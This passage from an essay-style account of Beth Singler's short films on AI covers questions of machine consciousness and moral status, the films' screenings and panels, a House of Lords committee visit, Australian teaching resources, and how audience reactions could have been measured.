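Whether machines that "think like us" should be free depends more on whether they feel than on how they think. If the bank's loan system experiences nothing, switching it off does it no wrong, however clever it is. People object to keeping a hen in a tiny cage even though it isn't clever. According to *In the mind of the machine* (Segal, 2025), Vold, a philosopher who joined the Leverhulme Centre in 2017, also sees debates about AI consciousness as closely intertwined with how people treat these systems morally.

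Singler wanted the fourth film to show how old this argument is. White Westerners went to other places and asked whether the people there were conscious as they were, and men asked the same about women. This history is a good reason to distrust confident denials of consciousness, particularly from people who benefit from them, but it isn't evidence that machines are conscious. The people in those cases could describe their own experience and had the same kind of brain as those who doubted them. Singler remains agnostic about whether people should treat robots better.

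Freedom also fits awkwardly with value alignment. Bostrom wanted machines motivated to pursue human values, and Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine human oversight. If such a machine were conscious, it might be happy, but only because its makers had chosen what would make it happy. Vold was working on both subjects at the time. The University of Toronto's list of her publications includes a 2019 paper with Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup and Adrian Weller on the motivations and risks of machine ethics.

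Merging with a machine, one of the film's subjects, may already have happened in a mild form. In 2018 Vold published a paper arguing for the extended mind, the idea that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind if they do a job the brain would otherwise do. The standard example is a man with a failing memory who looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries; for most people, the equivalent would now be a phone.

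In 2015, Vold had also written about whether the same reasoning applies to consciousness. This is harder to believe, because nobody thinks that part of a headache could take place in a notebook, even though a notebook can store an address. A brain implant that constantly exchanged signals with the neurons around it would be a better candidate than a notebook. Singler mentioned Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, which aims to link the brain to a machine. For her it was an example of robomorphism, because Musk expected people to need implants to keep up with computers, as if people were hardware that needed upgrading.

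If a woman with such an implant said she still felt like herself, her claim would be much more credible than a chatbot's, because she was conscious before the operation. But it wouldn't show whether the chip had become part of her experience or was only feeding signals into it, as a hearing aid does.

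## Screenings, teaching and audience response

By May 2017 Singler had taken *Pain in the Machine* to public talks and schools, according to the University of Cambridge. This was well before she finished the other three films, and it isn't clear whether she later took them into classrooms too. The university didn't name the schools.

*Friend in the Machine* had public screenings in October 2017 at the Cambridge Festival of Ideas and the Cambridge Film Festival, according to Cambridge Network. When the film reached YouTube that November, Singler asked visitors to her website to fill in a short online survey after watching it.

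### The House of Lords visit

Singler's team planned surveys for the whole series. On 16 November 2017, five days before *Friend in the Machine* went online, six members of the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee visited the Leverhulme Centre, and Singler told them about the films. The committee published a note of the meeting the following April in *AI in the UK* (2018). According to the note, her team made the films "to provoke debate about AI and its implications", released each one with surveys, and used the answers to produce figures on public opinion.

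The note is a little unreliable. It lists *Pain*, *Good* and *Ghost* but omits *Friend*, the only one of the later films that audiences had seen by then. *Good* came out eight months later and *Ghost* sixteen, so whoever wrote it probably mistook a plan for finished work. The note is decent evidence that the team meant to survey viewers of every film, but it doesn't reliably show that they did.

Singler (2026) mentions in her CV that the committee's report cites the films. The citation is in an appendix about the visit and isn't evidence that the films influenced any recommendation.

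The report is more useful for what other witnesses said about public engagement, in which researchers discuss their subject with people outside the university. Many AI researchers thought Hollywood and the press had made the public too negative about AI. They wanted engagement to build trust, and some feared that AI would meet the kind of hostility genetically modified crops had. Others replied that some uses of AI would not deserve trust. David Edgerton, a historian of technology, told the committee that the authorities should give people choices "over which they can exercise their collective judgment".

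These witnesses would judge the same film differently. Suppose a man watches *Friend in the Machine* and decides he doesn't want a robot looking after his mother. A researcher who fears a backlash might call that a failure, but Edgerton could call it a success if the man now understood what he was refusing. Singler says she aims to provoke debate, which is closer to Edgerton's view.

Her belief that the public knew little about AI also had some support. *AI in the UK* cites a survey for the Royal Society, published in April 2017, in which 89% of people had heard of at least one of eight uses of machine learning, but only 9% had heard the term "machine learning". The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in Britain, advised explaining the consequences of AI instead of how it works. The questions in the films' synopses are mostly about consequences, so an audience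 could have an opinion on them without knowing the term.

### Robots vs Loneliness?

Singler also used the films in talks. In January 2018 she was due to show the first half of *Pain in the Machine*, about six minutes, at a Cambridge roundtable on narratives and AI. She was also to discuss how accounts of AI can rely on dominant narratives and her films' role in public engagement, according to the announcement circulated by Foster (2018) in *Narratives and AI*. She took the same film to the Cheltenham Science Festival that June for a screening and panel.

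*Friend in the Machine* led to Singler joining a panel on its subject. The Lincoln Theological Institute's *Robots vs Loneliness* describes an interactive event about whether social robots can relieve loneliness or might make people lonelier than ever. The institute billed Singler as a Cambridge research associate and the film's producer. The description is undated, but the event probably took place in the year before October 2018, because the film was already on YouTube and Singler left her research associate post that month.

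The other panellists had quite different kinds of knowledge. Irena Papadopoulos, a professor of transcultural health and nursing at Middlesex University, was part of a European and Japanese study of culturally aware robots in healthcare. David Cameron lectured in human-computer interaction at the University of Sheffield. James Young had presented the BBC programmes *Sex Robots and Us* and *Can Robots Love Us?*

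Although a theological institute held the event, its description doesn't mention God or faith, much like the synopses of Singler's films.

Audience members could question the panel and join the debate. For example, someone could have asked Papadopoulos what happens when a care home robot gets a resident's customs wrong, and Cameron whether a designer could fix it. The institute put a full recording of the event online.

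### Two evenings in Cambridge

The team presented *Good in the Machine* on 18 July 2018 at a free event with a screening, a panel discussion and a drinks reception. Cambridge Network names the panellists as Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's executive director; Charlotte Stix, who worked there on AI policy; and Christopher Markou, whose PhD was on AI and the law.

A panel can cover what a fifteen-minute film has to leave out. The EU's GDPR, for example, had taken effect less than two months earlier, so no film finished by July could have covered much of how the law was working, but someone in the audience could have asked Markou. A panel also lets viewers object and get an answer. If someone thought that "our shared human values" don't exist, Cave could have defended the phrase or given it up.

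The format also has drawbacks. Two of the three panellists worked for a research centre that helped to fund the series, so they may have been less likely to criticise it. A confident panel can also lead people to accept an answer before they have had time to think about the question. I expect the drinks reception helped with this, because people who won't challenge a professor in front of a full room may do so over a drink.

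The announcement describes the film's intended audience as a "tech-savvy general public", but the Faraday Institute labels it "Introductory", as it does *Friend* and *Ghost*. Both could be right, since many people who are good with computers have never thought about machine ethics. But a free evening event in Cambridge or a film for the tech-savvy seems unlikely to reach people who know little about AI, such as the taxi driver who thought it meant artificial insemination.

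Singler reused the title that October for a talk, "Good in the Machine: AI, Society, and Ethics", at the FCA in London. She lists it among her corporate talks without spelling out the initials. If they stand for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, her listeners had more power than most people over how banks use automated decisions. It is unclear whether she showed the film.

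*Ghost in the Machine* launched on Thursday 14 March 2019, from 6 to 8 p.m., during the Cambridge Science Festival. Cambridge Network again advertised a screening, a panel and a reception, but this time did not name the panellists. The publicity included questions from *Friend* and *Good*, so the audience may have seen all four films, which would have taken up to an hour of the two-hour event.

The film was launched at an art exhibition called *Ground Zero Earth*. In it, five artists explored the work of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival, according to CSER's *Rise of the Machines short film screening* (2019). The setting was slightly awkward because Singler wanted to get people away from stories about the end of the world. But it may have brought in visitors who came for the art and would not have booked a talk on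 consciousness.

### Australian classrooms

*Good in the Machine* travelled furthest, as an entry in the 2019 SCINEMA festival, which Australia's Science Channel describes as the largest science film festival in the southern hemisphere. SCINEMA premieres films across Australia each June and runs a community programme in August, during National Science Week. The channel calls the film a "Festival Entry" and mentions no prize. It gives no screening dates for the film, so it is uncertain how many Australians saw it at the festival. Its page for the film gives Singler a writing credit alongside Ramsay and Uren.

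The same page links to a teacher resource, which is part of the education work of the Royal Institution of Australia. Teachers can download it free once they register. The public page lists these subjects:

- biological sciences: ecosystems, the body and living things
- physical sciences: energy
- additional topics: careers, maths, technology and engineering

It also lists concepts for teachers in South Australia, such as "Interdependence and Ecosystems", "Diversity and Evolution" and "Form and Function". It gives no age range and describes no exercises.

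The list of topics is odd for a film about ethics. Technology and engineering fit, and evolution might, because the resource's description says the film questions the origins of human morality. A biology class could reasonably discuss whether it matters that people's sense of fairness evolved while a machine's came from a developer. Ecosystems and energy are harder to explain. Perhaps the institution had to choose from a fixed list of science topics, or perhaps the exercises cover themes that the film's synopsis doesn't suggest. A teacher looking for a lesson on ethics could easily miss the resource.

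It is also unclear whether any university course assigns the films. Singler has taught "Artificial Intelligence, Religions and Ethics" and "Religion, Speculative Fiction, and Popular Culture" at the University of Zurich. The films would suit both courses, but her CV lists the course titles and not what students watch. In February 2019, a month before the launch of *Ghost*, she taught sessions on transhumanism and on AI as "technological eschatology" for a master's course at Sarum College in Salisbury. Those subjects are closer to her research on religion than to the films.

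### What viewers thought

In 2020, Singler told Radical AI that the films had not "blown up massively virally", but that the people who had seen them were very positive. Her claim about the films' limited reach is easy to believe, since filmmakers rarely understate their audience. Her impression of viewers' reactions probably reflects what people said to her at screenings and online, and people seldom criticise a film directly to its maker.

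No substantial review or criticism of the three later films seems to have appeared. The podcast Artificial Intelligence and You called Singler's films "dramatic documentaries", but it was introducing her as a guest, so this is closer to publicity than to a review.

Neither Singler nor the film company seems to have published audience figures. In *Rise of the Machines short films on AI and robotics available online*, Singler announces the prize for *Pain in the Machine* but gives no number of views. The prize shows that a panel of judges admired the first film, but they did not judge the other three or measure what viewers had learned.

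Reliable view counts would help a little, mainly by showing whether the films had reached hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands. They would still be a rough guide, because a single view might be a teacher playing *Good in the Machine* to thirty pupils or one person who stops watching after the opening titles.

No results from the viewer surveys seem to be public. Even if the team released them, they would be weak evidence of public opinion, because people who watch a film about companion robots to the end and then volunteer to answer questions about it are probably more interested in robots than most. The survey for *Friend in the Machine* also came after the film. If, for example, 70% of respondents said that a robot could never be a true friend, nobody could tell whether the film had persuaded them or they had already thought so.

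The organisers could easily have measured the film's effect by giving half the audience, chosen at random, a questionnaire before the film and the other half the same questionnaire afterwards. Any large difference between the halves would probably be due to the film. With fifty people in each half, a gap of up to about 20 percentage points could still be due to chance, so the team would have needed to combine results from several screenings. They could also have repeated the questionnaire after the panel, to see whether the discussion added anything, and three months later, to see whether any effect lasted.

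The choice of questions also matters, particularly for a film meant to provoke debate. In a hypothetical group of ten people at the launch of *Ghost in the Machine*, five might arrive certain that a machine could be conscious and five certain that it could not. Singler's team might have been pleased if all ten went home unsure, because they thought the question had no known solution. But on a scale from one to five, the average answer would be three both before and after the film, so a survey that reported only the average would show no effect.

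Singler doesn't appear to have tracked the spread of her films as she did that of a conspiracy theory in late 2018. The theory, which circulated on social media, was about 29 Japanese scientists supposedly killed by their own robots. She used digital tools to record who was discussing it, partly to see whether her own interest was helping it spread. In her blog post *29 Scientists*, she also defended her right to speak about AI without building it, and wrote that her perspective had "value and even impact", citing her talks and films.
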